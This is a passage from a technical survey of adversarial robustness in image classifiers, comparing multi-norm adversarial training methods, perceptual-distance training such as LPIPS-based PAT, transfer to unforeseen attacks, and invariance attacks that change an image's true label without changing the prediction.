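MSD can therefore switch norms at any step of its search. On MNIST, with the same radii that Tramèr and Boneh used, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for max training and 34.9% for avg training. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, MSD reached 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for avg training and 34.9% for max training.

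Maini and colleagues also found MSD much easier to tune. On MNIST, MSD exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of the settings they tried, while max training exceeded 40% union accuracy in only 10% of them. Nearly all the networks scored above 50% when tested only with gradient attacks, so most of the failures were due to gradient masking. The MSD network had fewer thresholding filters, which fits Tramèr and Boneh's explanation.

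The size of the improvement is uncertain. Tramèr and Boneh's max-trained MNIST network had scored 52.4%, ten points more than the version Maini and colleagues trained. When Croce and Hein retrained the methods on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions, max and MSD were nearly tied, at 44.0% and 43.9%. In their experiments, MSD's clearest advantage was speed. It took 306 seconds per epoch in a separate fine-tuning test, compared with 466 for max and 151 for training in L∞ alone.

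### Training only on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein found that training on L2 attacks is often unnecessary. For a linear classifier with weights w, an L∞ attacker of radius ε∞ can lower the score by ε∞‖w‖₁, and an L1 attacker of radius ε₁ can lower it by ε₁‖w‖∞. An L2 attacker of radius r can lower it by r‖w‖₂. Since

‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞

a linear classifier that resists the first two attacks also resists every L2 perturbation up to a length of √(ε₁ε∞). With radii of 12 and 8/255, this is about 0.61, and Croce and Hein give an exact value of 0.62. Both exceed the usual L2 radius of 0.5.

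Without linearity, the guaranteed L2 radius drops to 0.22, the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of the L1 and L∞ balls. A network could therefore resist both attacks and still fail against an L2 perturbation of size 0.5. Croce and Hein tested several pairs of L1 and L∞ radii with the same product. The L2 radius guaranteed without linearity ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, but the trained networks were about equally robust in L2, as the linear formula predicts.

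E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training) runs either an L1 or an L∞ attack on each batch. During fine-tuning, it more often chooses the norm with the higher current error. An epoch took 160 seconds, slightly longer than an epoch of training in one norm.

E-AT made it practical to adapt large networks that already resisted one norm. Three epochs of E-AT on a large L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network raised its L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. One epoch on an ImageNet transformer raised union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%.

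### RAMP and its successors

Jiang and Singh (2024) found in *RAMP* that fine-tuning an L∞-trained network on L1 attacks for a single epoch already removes much of its L∞ robustness. To add L1 robustness while keeping more of the L∞ robustness, RAMP attacks each image in both norms and trains on the worse result. If the network classifies the L∞ version correctly, an extra term in the loss pulls its class probabilities for the L1 version towards those for the L∞ version. When training from scratch, RAMP also mixes in weight updates from ordinary training in each layer where they point in a similar direction to the adversarial updates.

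The next table compares the methods on a small CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, using the usual radii. All the figures except RAMP's come from Croce and Hein.

| Training | Unaltered images | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
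| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

RAMP's lead over max training is about the size of the variation between runs. The more striking result is that the extra coverage sacrifices little accuracy. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm, and the L∞ specialist reached only 48.1% in its own norm. The best methods reach a union accuracy within about four points of that, compared with 6.3% for the L∞ specialist.

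Large networks lose more robust accuracy when fine-tuned to cover several norms. The large L∞-trained network that Croce and Hein fine-tuned had 65.6% accuracy against L∞ attacks, but its union accuracy was 53.3% after fine-tuning with RAMP. E-AT reached 51.6% on the same network in Jiang and Singh's tests. On the ImageNet transformer, Jiang and Singh measured union accuracy of 29.1% for RAMP and 23.4% for E-AT, although Croce and Hein had reported 26.7% for E-AT.

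The choice of radii also affects which method works best. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 radius to 1.5, the geometric argument for skipping L2 no longer applied, and E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for max and 37.1% for RAMP. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to RAMP and reports the best union accuracy so far, both at this L2 radius and at an L∞ radius of 2/255 with the usual L2 and L1 radii.

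In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) let parts of the network specialise. They train one network against L1 perturbations and another against L∞ perturbations, then find a curve of intermediate weights along which the networks remain fairly robust. From this curve, they choose the network that does best on unaltered images and one network for each of the three norms. In three layers of the final model, a small router selects one of these four sets of weights for each input. All other layers are shared.

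Under AutoAttack, the routed model's union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.8%. But attackers can also target the router. Zhang and Wang built an L∞ attack to steer each image towards the L1 specialist and make that specialist misclassify it. The attack reduced accuracy to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100. If these figures are for the whole model, its true union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is below the 15.2% measured for MSD.

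AutoAttack could miss this weakness almost entirely. When Zhang and Wang allowed more specialised weights on ImageNet-100, measured L∞ accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.5%, but accuracy under the steering attack fell from 38.2% to 15.7%.

### Sparse and dense perturbations

Even within one norm, different attacks find different kinds of perturbation. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and colleagues used the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ to measure how widely each perturbation was spread. On a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio is 1 if a single value changes and about 55 if all 3,072 values change equally.

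L1 attacks produced sparse perturbations, and L∞ attacks produced dense ones with changes of similar size. L2 perturbations were also dense, but the sizes of the changes varied more. Switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss also changed the pattern, and PWCF, a general-purpose constrained solver, found a wider range of patterns than APGD.

Liang and colleagues explain that the usual perturbation radii extend well past the nearest decision boundary for many images. The ball of allowed perturbations then contains many that cause an error, some sparse and some dense, and the attack method determines which ones the attack finds. They argue that a network trained on one type of attack may become robust only to the patterns it was trained on, which would explain why robustness transfers poorly between norms.

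Their evidence for this is indirect, because they did not train networks on different patterns within the same norm. In their tests, combining APGD and PWCF with both losses brought measured L2 and L∞ accuracy at most two points below the result of the best single attack. Switching norms can lower accuracy by more than 40 points, so which perturbations the norm ball allows seems to matter much more than which pattern an attack finds inside it.

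Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values by capping the change to each value while keeping the L1 budget fixed. On ordinary networks, the attacks mostly did not depend on such changes. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the original success rate, with a median of 97%. The largest change in a typical perturbation fell by about 80%, and the attack spread its budget over nearly three times as many values.

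The attack has to search within the cap from the start. On one CIFAR-10 network, Shirian and colleagues found that APGD succeeded 92.2% of the time when it applied a cap of 16/255 at every step, compared with 46.7% when they clipped its finished perturbations to the same cap.

Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. On L∞-trained transformers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, APGD kept 95% of its success only without a cap, and even a cap of 64/255 was too tight. This fits the geometry, because when the cap equals the training radius, every capped L1 perturbation lies inside the L∞ ball that the network was trained on, and the attacker needs larger changes to get outside it. SLIDE, however, kept its full success rate on the ImageNet transformer with a cap of 4/255, possibly because the capped version also used a different projection.

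### Robustness at other radii

Robustness does not transfer perfectly between radii of the same norm either. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network at five L∞ radii and tested each version at all five with 20-step PGD. The last row shows their own method, a single network that receives the radius as an extra input.

| Training radius | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
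|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| Radius as an input | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

Among networks each trained at a single radius, the best at a given test radius was nearly always the one trained at that radius. Training at a larger radius also covers smaller perturbations, since the smaller balls lie inside the larger one, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered and slightly altered images. A network trained at a smaller radius is much weaker against perturbations beyond that radius.

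Hou and Liu's network uses the radius to rescale and shift its internal features, which increases its parameter count by 4.6%. During training, each attack uses a randomly chosen radius. On CIFAR-10, the network matched or beat nearly all the specialists. The method did less well with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, where its accuracy at 8/255 was 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for the specialist.

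The figures for this method also assume that the defender sets the input to the attacker's radius. Hou and Liu report that the network tolerates a mismatch, but a defender who doesn't know the radius still has to choose a setting, which determines how much accuracy the network loses on unaltered images.

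## Changes that no norm describes and perceptual distances

A network trained in several norms, or at several radii, still learns only from images whose colour values have changed by limited amounts. Shifting an image very slightly can exceed all the usual limits. Suppose a 32-by-32-pixel image, the size used in CIFAR-10, is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the edge one pixel to the left turns 32 pixels from black to white, so 96 colour values change by the full range of 1.

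| Measure | Size of the one-pixel shift | Usual CIFAR-10 limit |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 8/255, about 0.03 |
| L2 | √96, about 9.8 | 0.5 |
| L1 | 96 | 12 |

A person would hardly notice the shift, but its L∞ size is about 32 times the limit and its L2 size about 20 times.

Changes of the same size under a norm can also have very different effects. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. The picture still showed a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of a different class. An L∞ ball large enough to contain the blur therefore also contains a change that alters the correct label.

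Norms remain popular partly because they are easy to define and search. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as imperfect models of human perception that still specify exactly what an attacker may do.

### How attackers search other perturbation sets

Other perturbation sets are defined by the process that changes the image, such as rotating it or adding fog. The attacker searches over the settings of that process. If the image varies smoothly with the settings, backpropagation gives a gradient with respect to them, and PGD can adjust them just as it adjusts pixel values.

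| Change | What the attacker adjusts | Usual search |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | One angle and two distances | Trying many combinations |
| Warp | A small displacement for each pixel | Gradient |
| Recolouring | A mapping from old colours to new ones | Gradient |
| Wasserstein | How much brightness moves between pixels | Gradient, with a special projection |
| JPEG | The numbers that a compressed file stores | Gradient |
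| Fog and snow | The settings of a program that draws weather | Gradient |
| Patch | Everything inside a small area | Gradient |
| Generated image | The code that a generative model turns into a picture | Gradient |

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used PGD to search for warps, which they call elastic deformations. Their attack gives every pixel a horizontal and a vertical displacement of at most ε, then blurs the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together. Each pixel takes its new colour from the displaced position. For example, a displacement of half a pixel to the right gives the average of the pixel and its right-hand neighbour. This averaging makes the image vary smoothly with the displacements, so the attacker can follow a gradient.

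Recolouring attacks such as ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi introduced in 2019, apply one colour mapping to the whole image. Pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, so the result looks more like a change of lighting than like noise.

The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as mass and multiplies the amount moved by how far it travels. Moving a brightness of 0.6 two pixels gives a distance of 1.2, and moving it ten pixels gives 6. The L1 size of the change is 1.2 in both cases, because one pixel loses 0.6 and another gains 0.6. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter ran PGD with this distance in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019). They approximated the projection, which is the difficult step, with an iterative method for transport problems.

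Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added four attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Their JPEG attack runs PGD on the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses. Their fog attack adjusts the numbers inside a standard algorithm for drawing fog, and their snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes. The fourth covers the image with striped patterns known as Gabor noise. Fog or snow drawn at random hardly affected the classifiers, while the optimised versions caused confident errors. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones, so the attack did not work simply by hiding more of the picture.

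A patch attack may change a small area of an image in any way, and the result is usually visible. Attackers have printed these patches as stickers for stop signs and as patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition. Attacks built on generative models go furthest from the original pixels, but Kang and colleagues consider the early ones weak or unstable, because an attack can be no better than its generative model.

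Nearly all these attacks use gradients, so a network trained with PGD in an L∞ ball is vulnerable to them mainly because of the set of perturbations it trained on. Rotation is the main exception, because its three settings have few enough combinations to try directly. Warps are harder to search than norm balls. Kang and colleagues trained against warps with 30 PGD steps, instead of the 10 they used for L∞ and L2, and doubted that even 30 fully solved the search.

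### Transfer between perturbation types

Kang and colleagues measured how far training on one kind of change protects against another. They used full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and five perturbation types: L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and warps. Each type came in six or seven sizes, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained a separate 50-layer network for each attack and tested it against all the others. Each attack pushed the image towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

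Training on warps transferred worst. When the maximum displacement was four pixels or more, it generally raised accuracy against large warps but lowered accuracy against every other type of attack. L2 training did best overall. It was slightly worse than L∞ training against L∞ attacks but better against everything else.

The range of sizes tested affects such conclusions. Kang and colleagues showed that they could make L1 attacks and warps look stronger than they were by choosing a biased range. A network trained in L2 also seemed to resist warps well when they were small, and only larger warps revealed its weakness.

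Their study of unforeseen adversaries therefore scores a network at six sizes of each attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by training on that attack)

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks and averaged each network's scores over L1, warp, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks. A score of 50 means that the network is half as accurate, overall, as networks trained against that attack. The table shows some of the networks trained against L∞ and L2 attacks.

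| Training | Unaltered images | L∞ score | L2 score | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1200/255 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Norm-based training transfers to some extent, since even the worst of these trained networks scored more than twice as high on the other attacks as the ordinary network. But increasing the L∞ radius eventually weakened this transfer. Raising it from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L∞ score by 17 points and lowered the average on the other attacks by almost five points. A developer who chose the network with the best L∞ score would have picked one less robust to the other attacks.

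Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) later expanded the benchmark to eighteen new attacks in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*. They found that existing robustness measures did not capture robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that some other training strategies did better than the standard ones.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison on CIFAR-10, testing 16 defended networks against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. Each network's accuracy was divided by that of a small network trained on the attack in question, then multiplied by 100. The best average score was 67.76, for a network trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with extra data. The best worst-case score was 3.30, which means that for at least one attack, the small network trained on it was about 30 times as accurate as the defended network with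 that score. Every defended network was less accurate against its worst attack than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

The worst-case score is deliberately harsh, because one failure in 180 determines it. The scores for single attack types show the same weakness to a lesser degree. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. Averaged over attack strengths, no network scored above 38.48 on elastic warps, or above 50.35 on StAdv, an earlier warping attack.

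Changes that help against a single norm did not always help across attacks. Dai and colleagues found that 18- and 34-layer networks generally did better across attacks than 50- and 101-layer ones. Extra synthetic training images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training also raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks did worse against elastic warps.

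### Measuring distance with a neural network

Adding more attack types to training one by one will always leave some out. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead tried to train on every change that a person would not notice. No formula describes that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images. It works as follows:

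1. Run both images through the same convolutional network and record the activations, the outputs of its internal layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the activations so that their L2 length is 1.
3. Divide the activations of each layer by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers do not dominate, and join them into one long list, φ(x).
4. Take the L2 distance between the two lists: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

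Suppose a layer has two filters, which respond to one spot in the original image with strengths 3 and 4. LPIPS scales these to (0.6, 0.8). If an altered image produces (6, 8), the scaled values are the same and the distance at that spot is zero. If it produces (4, 3), the scaled values are (0.8, 0.6) and the distance is 0.28. The LPIPS distance therefore depends on the relative strengths of the responses at each spot, not on their overall strength.

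The original LPIPS also weights the activations using human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because the distance works well without them.

The study tested the perceptual distance on people recruited online. Each participant saw an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and a second image for one second, then decided whether the two images were the same. The pairs covered seven attacks, each at three strengths, and the study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called identical images different only 4.1% of the time.

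LPIPS matched these answers best when it used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The correlation between the average distance for an attack and the share of pairs that participants called different was 0.94. Even a network with random weights matched human answers better than the L2 distance did. However, the correlation compares averages over at most 21 attacks, so it doesn't show that LPIPS is equally accurate for each image, which matters because an attacker looks for images on which the distance is wrong.

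### Searching within a perceptual distance

PGD must find the best direction for a small step and project the result back into the allowed set. Both operations are simple for a norm ball and difficult for LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that handle these difficulties in different ways.

Perceptual PGD approximates both the loss and the activations as linear near the current image. If g is the gradient of the loss and J contains the rate at which each activation changes with each colour value, the best step δ of perceptual size η solves

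maximise g · δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

The solution points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. Suppose an image has two colour values that affect the loss equally, so g = (1, 1), but the first changes the activations four times as much as the second. Then (JᵀJ)⁻¹g is (1/16, 1), so the attack moves the second value 16 times as far as the first, putting most of the change where it adds little to the distance. For a real image, inverting JᵀJ takes too much computation, so the attack approximates the solution with five rounds of a standard iterative method, and it also approximates the projection.

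The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty. If M is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, the attack maximises

M − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the allowed distance and grows steadily outside it. LPA starts with a penalty weight of λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result lies too far from the original, for up to five attempts. If the final image is still too far away, LPA projects it to within the allowed distance.

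### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the same min-max objective and training loop as ordinary adversarial training, but it searches within an LPIPS limit instead of a norm ball. The search is a faster version of LPA that makes a single attempt, raising λ from 1 to 10 as it runs, and skips the projection. Its results can therefore lie outside the limit, so Laidlaw and colleagues use it for training but not for testing.

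The distance can be computed with a separate AlexNet or with the network being trained. The second option takes less computation. With ten steps, the search needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with 31 and 21 when the network is separate. PGD needs ten of each. Using the network being trained also changes the perturbation set whenever the weights change.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for an L∞ radius of 8/255, an L2 radius of 1, and the original limits of the StAdv warping attack and ReColorAdv. The last column gives union accuracy over all four attacks.

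| Training | Unaltered images | L∞ | L2 | Warp | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warp | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Worst of all four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
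| PAT, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

PAT matched or beat training on all four attacks without using any of them, and took about a quarter of the time. With the AlexNet distance, it resisted warps better than the network trained on warps. However, PAT was less accurate against L∞ attacks, and the AlexNet version was 15 points less accurate on unaltered images than L∞ training.

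On the 100-class ImageNet subset, Laidlaw and colleagues added JPEG attacks. The PAT network that used its own distance was 32.5% accurate under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. Almost all of the gain over L2 training came from warps, where PAT raised accuracy from 22.8% to 51.3%, and recolouring, where it raised accuracy from 31.2% to 45.1%. PAT was three or four points worse than L2 training against L2 and JPEG attacks, and one point worse against L∞ attacks.

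Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the transfer to how LPIPS scales different changes. Warps, recolourings and noise that people find about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 and L∞ sizes. An L∞ ball would have to be very large to contain them all, whereas a moderate LPIPS limit can cover most of them.

The attacks were new to the network, but most of the images they produced lay in or near the set it had trained on. A visible patch lies outside that set, so these results give no particular reason to expect PAT to make a network robust to patches.

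### How well PAT covers its own set

PAT networks do poorly against a thorough search of the perturbations they were meant to resist. LPA reduced their accuracy to at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset, although these were the best results of any network that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. PAT made warps and recolourings harder to exploit, but nearly every image still had adversarial examples elsewhere within the LPIPS limit.

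*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* later lowered even these figures by retesting a PAT network for the ImageNet subset with the PWCF solver, at an LPIPS limit of 0.5. All the attacks in the table used the same type of loss.

| Attack | Images on which it succeeded within the limit | Results outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Fast version of LPA, used in training | 56.8% | 41.6% |
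| LPA | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| PWCF | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A researcher who used only perceptual PGD would have measured a robust accuracy of over 60% when the true figure was zero. This gap is much larger than any that complete verifiers have found for ordinary PGD on PGD-trained networks, which suggests that gradient searches are less reliable in sets with a complicated shape. In addition, two-fifths of the results from the search used in training were outside the set.

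Liang and colleagues, who ran this test, also measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example for 85 images. All the distances were far below 0.5, and they concluded that 0.5 was too generous a limit. The short distances could equally mean that the network had gained little robustness in LPIPS. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what people see at a distance of 0.5, which no solver can measure.

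In Dai and colleagues' benchmark, two networks trained with perceptual attacks had the best worst-case scores of the 16 tested, but those scores were only 3.30 and 3.04 out of 100.

The distance itself can also be attacked. LPIPS is computed from a neural network's activations, and Muthukumar and colleagues cite several studies in which small, deliberate changes to an image made such distances misleading. An attacker can use an image that looks unchanged but has a large distance, so that it falls outside the set covered by training. If an image looks clearly different but has a small distance, training pushes the network to keep its output the same despite a change that matters. Researchers have since built perceptual distances with provable limits on how much a small change can affect them, but these limits do not ensure that the distances match human judgments of similarity.

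When a network supplies its own distance, it could also lower its training loss by exaggerating the distance of harmful changes, which would shrink the set. The evidence is inconsistent. Under LPA with distance measured by a separate AlexNet, the network trained with its own distance was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the one trained with AlexNet's (2.1% versus 9.8%), but slightly more accurate on the ImageNet subset (2.4% versus 1.6%).

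### Sets learned from examples

Developers who know what kind of change to expect can learn the perturbation set from examples. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter trained a generative model on pairs of original and altered images, such as the same scene under two different lights. The model takes an original image and a short code z and produces an altered version. The perturbation set is everything the model produces from codes with an L2 length of at most ε. PGD then searches over codes instead of pixels, so it can search an ordinary norm ball even when nobody can write the change as a formula.

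The approach needs suitable pairs and covers only the changes the generator has learned to reproduce. Muthukumar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on a fixed list of corruptions can overfit to particular types, and a learned set may have the same weakness.

### A measure that depends on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues derive their own measure, projected displacement, from ordinary labelled data. It treats a change as dangerous to the extent that it moves an image towards images of other classes. For an image x and a training image x̃ from another class, let u be the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. The threat of a change δ is

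threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of [ max(δ · u, 0) / (½ · ‖x̃ − x‖₂) ]

A threat of 1 means the change covers half the distance to an image of another class. For example, suppose x is at (0, 0) and the only image from another class is at (4, 0). The changes (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, 0) all have an L2 length of 3. The first has a threat of 3/2 = 1.5, while the other two have zero threat because neither moves x towards the other class.

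The same change can therefore be safe for one image and dangerous for another. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues used 50 representative images from each class, so each image has 49,950 directions to avoid. Even strong random noise has a low threat, because in an image with 150,528 values the noise is nearly at right angles to any particular direction.

One test compared projected displacement with L∞, L2 and DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance tuned on human judgements. It applied 150 combinations of corruption and severity to 5,000 ImageNet images each, and compared the resulting changes with the differences between images from different classes. Many harmless corruptions were as large in L∞ as the changes that swapped one class for another, so no L∞ limit could separate the two groups. Projected displacement and DreamSim both separated them fairly well, although both rated severe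 weather effects as dangerous.

Unlike an LPIPS ball, the set of changes below a given threat is convex: a straight line between two allowed changes stays inside it. PGD can therefore project onto it reliably. Muthukumar and colleagues attacked ImageNet models from RobustBench with AutoAttack at an L∞ radius of 16/255, then projected the results so that they also satisfied a limit on threat. The projection raised the most robust model's accuracy from 25% to 32% and another model's from 4% to 17%.

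Some increase was inevitable, because the second limit can only remove perturbations. The attack was also weak. Shirian and colleagues found in L1 tests that applying a limit after the search, rather than during it, could halve an attack's success. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to a set often give lower accuracies. They also kept the L∞ limit, so the experiment did not test the large blurs and colour changes that motivated the measure. They have not yet trained a network with the measure.

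### Unseen attacks in 2026

Recent tests outside image classification have found similarly poor transfer. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares two attacks on detectors that read program files as images. PGD changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise makes a few larger changes that preserve the program's structure and finds them with a tree search instead of a gradient. Training on MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. A PGD radius of 8/255 was not reliably better than 2/255 either. The paper concludes that robustness is a property of the model and the attack together, not of the model alone.

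*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trained a detector on one patch and tested it on nine others. Adding random noise during training did not make it more robust to the new patches.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) examines whether records of known network attacks, altered with FGSM and PGD, can substitute for new attacks. Some developers of intrusion detectors use altered records this way because they have few examples of new attacks. Detectors that were barely affected by the alterations still missed most traffic from attack families absent from training. Accuracy on the altered records overstated detection of the new families by 24 to 72 percentage points and was useful only for ranking detectors roughly. A new kind of intrusion need not resemble any known one, so it may lie outside every perturbation set built around the training examples, whatever distance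 defines the set.

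## When the perturbation set includes changes that matter

If a developer widens the perturbation set far enough to guard against unforeseen attacks, the set will include changes that alter the correct label. Adversarial training keeps the old label for these inputs, as it does for all others, and penalises the network for responding to the change.

In the extreme case of an L∞ ball of radius 0.5, the attacker can turn every image uniformly grey. With ten equally common classes, the same grey image can then appear in training with any of ten labels, so no network can have a robust loss below ln 10, about 2.30. A network that ignores the image and gives every class a probability of 0.1 has exactly this loss.

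At smaller radii, a similar conflict arises whenever two images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, because the balls around them overlap. If the training images are farther apart than that, a network can satisfy the objective perfectly and still misclassify altered images whose correct label has changed.

### Invariance attacks

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied changes to an image that alter its correct label but not the model's prediction, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

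The pixel thresholds that make MNIST networks robust in L∞ also leave them open to these invariance attacks. If a network sets every pixel below 0.5 to black, an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes of brightness 0.45. A person sees a 4, but the thresholded image does not change.

Jacobsen and colleagues also showed that testing for only one kind of error can miss the other. Their classifier had to distinguish points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It measured each point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates, yet was nearly 100% accurate on test points. An ordinary attack can fool it only on the outer sphere, by moving some of a point's length into the ten unused coordinates. An invariance attack works only on the inner sphere, by stretching the unused coordinates until the point reaches the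 outer sphere, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then ran invariance attacks on robust MNIST networks. Their L0 attack works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, and slightly rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of other digits.
2. Choose the result that differs from the test digit in the fewest pixels.
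3. Group the large differences into clusters, and try copying different combinations of clusters onto the test digit.
4. Use a generative model to select the most convincing example of the new digit.

The successful images differed from the originals in 26 of their 784 pixels on average. The simpler L∞ attack moved every pixel by up to ε towards a chosen digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limits.

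Forty people labelled the images, which were mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The success rate was 55% for the L0 images, 21% for the L∞ images at ε = 0.3, 37% for those at ε = 0.4, and 88% for the handmade images at ε = 0.4.

The table compares each network's ordinary robust accuracy with how often it gave the new label that people assigned to images from the successful automated attacks. Binary-ABS is a defence that thresholds pixels.

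| Network | Robust accuracy, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement, L0 changes | Agreement, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement, L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD, L∞ 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD, L2 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The last two columns cover only 21 and 37 images, and the undefended network also got most of the 0.3 images wrong. But every robust network agreed with people less often than the undefended one did.

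Agreement also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues raised the training radius. A network trained with PGD at 0.2 did worse than the undefended network on invariance attacks of size 0.3, even though it had little protection against PGD at that size, where it was only 6% accurate.

Certified training has the same problem. One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated L∞ images at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, so the network misclassifies any image there whose correct label has changed.

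### How an overly robust network can still score well

Standard test sets may not contain the images that would expose this problem. MNIST consists of centred, straightened digits, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that even an infinite number of such digits might not include their altered images. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the label in the dataset but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, and still does so under large L∞ perturbations.

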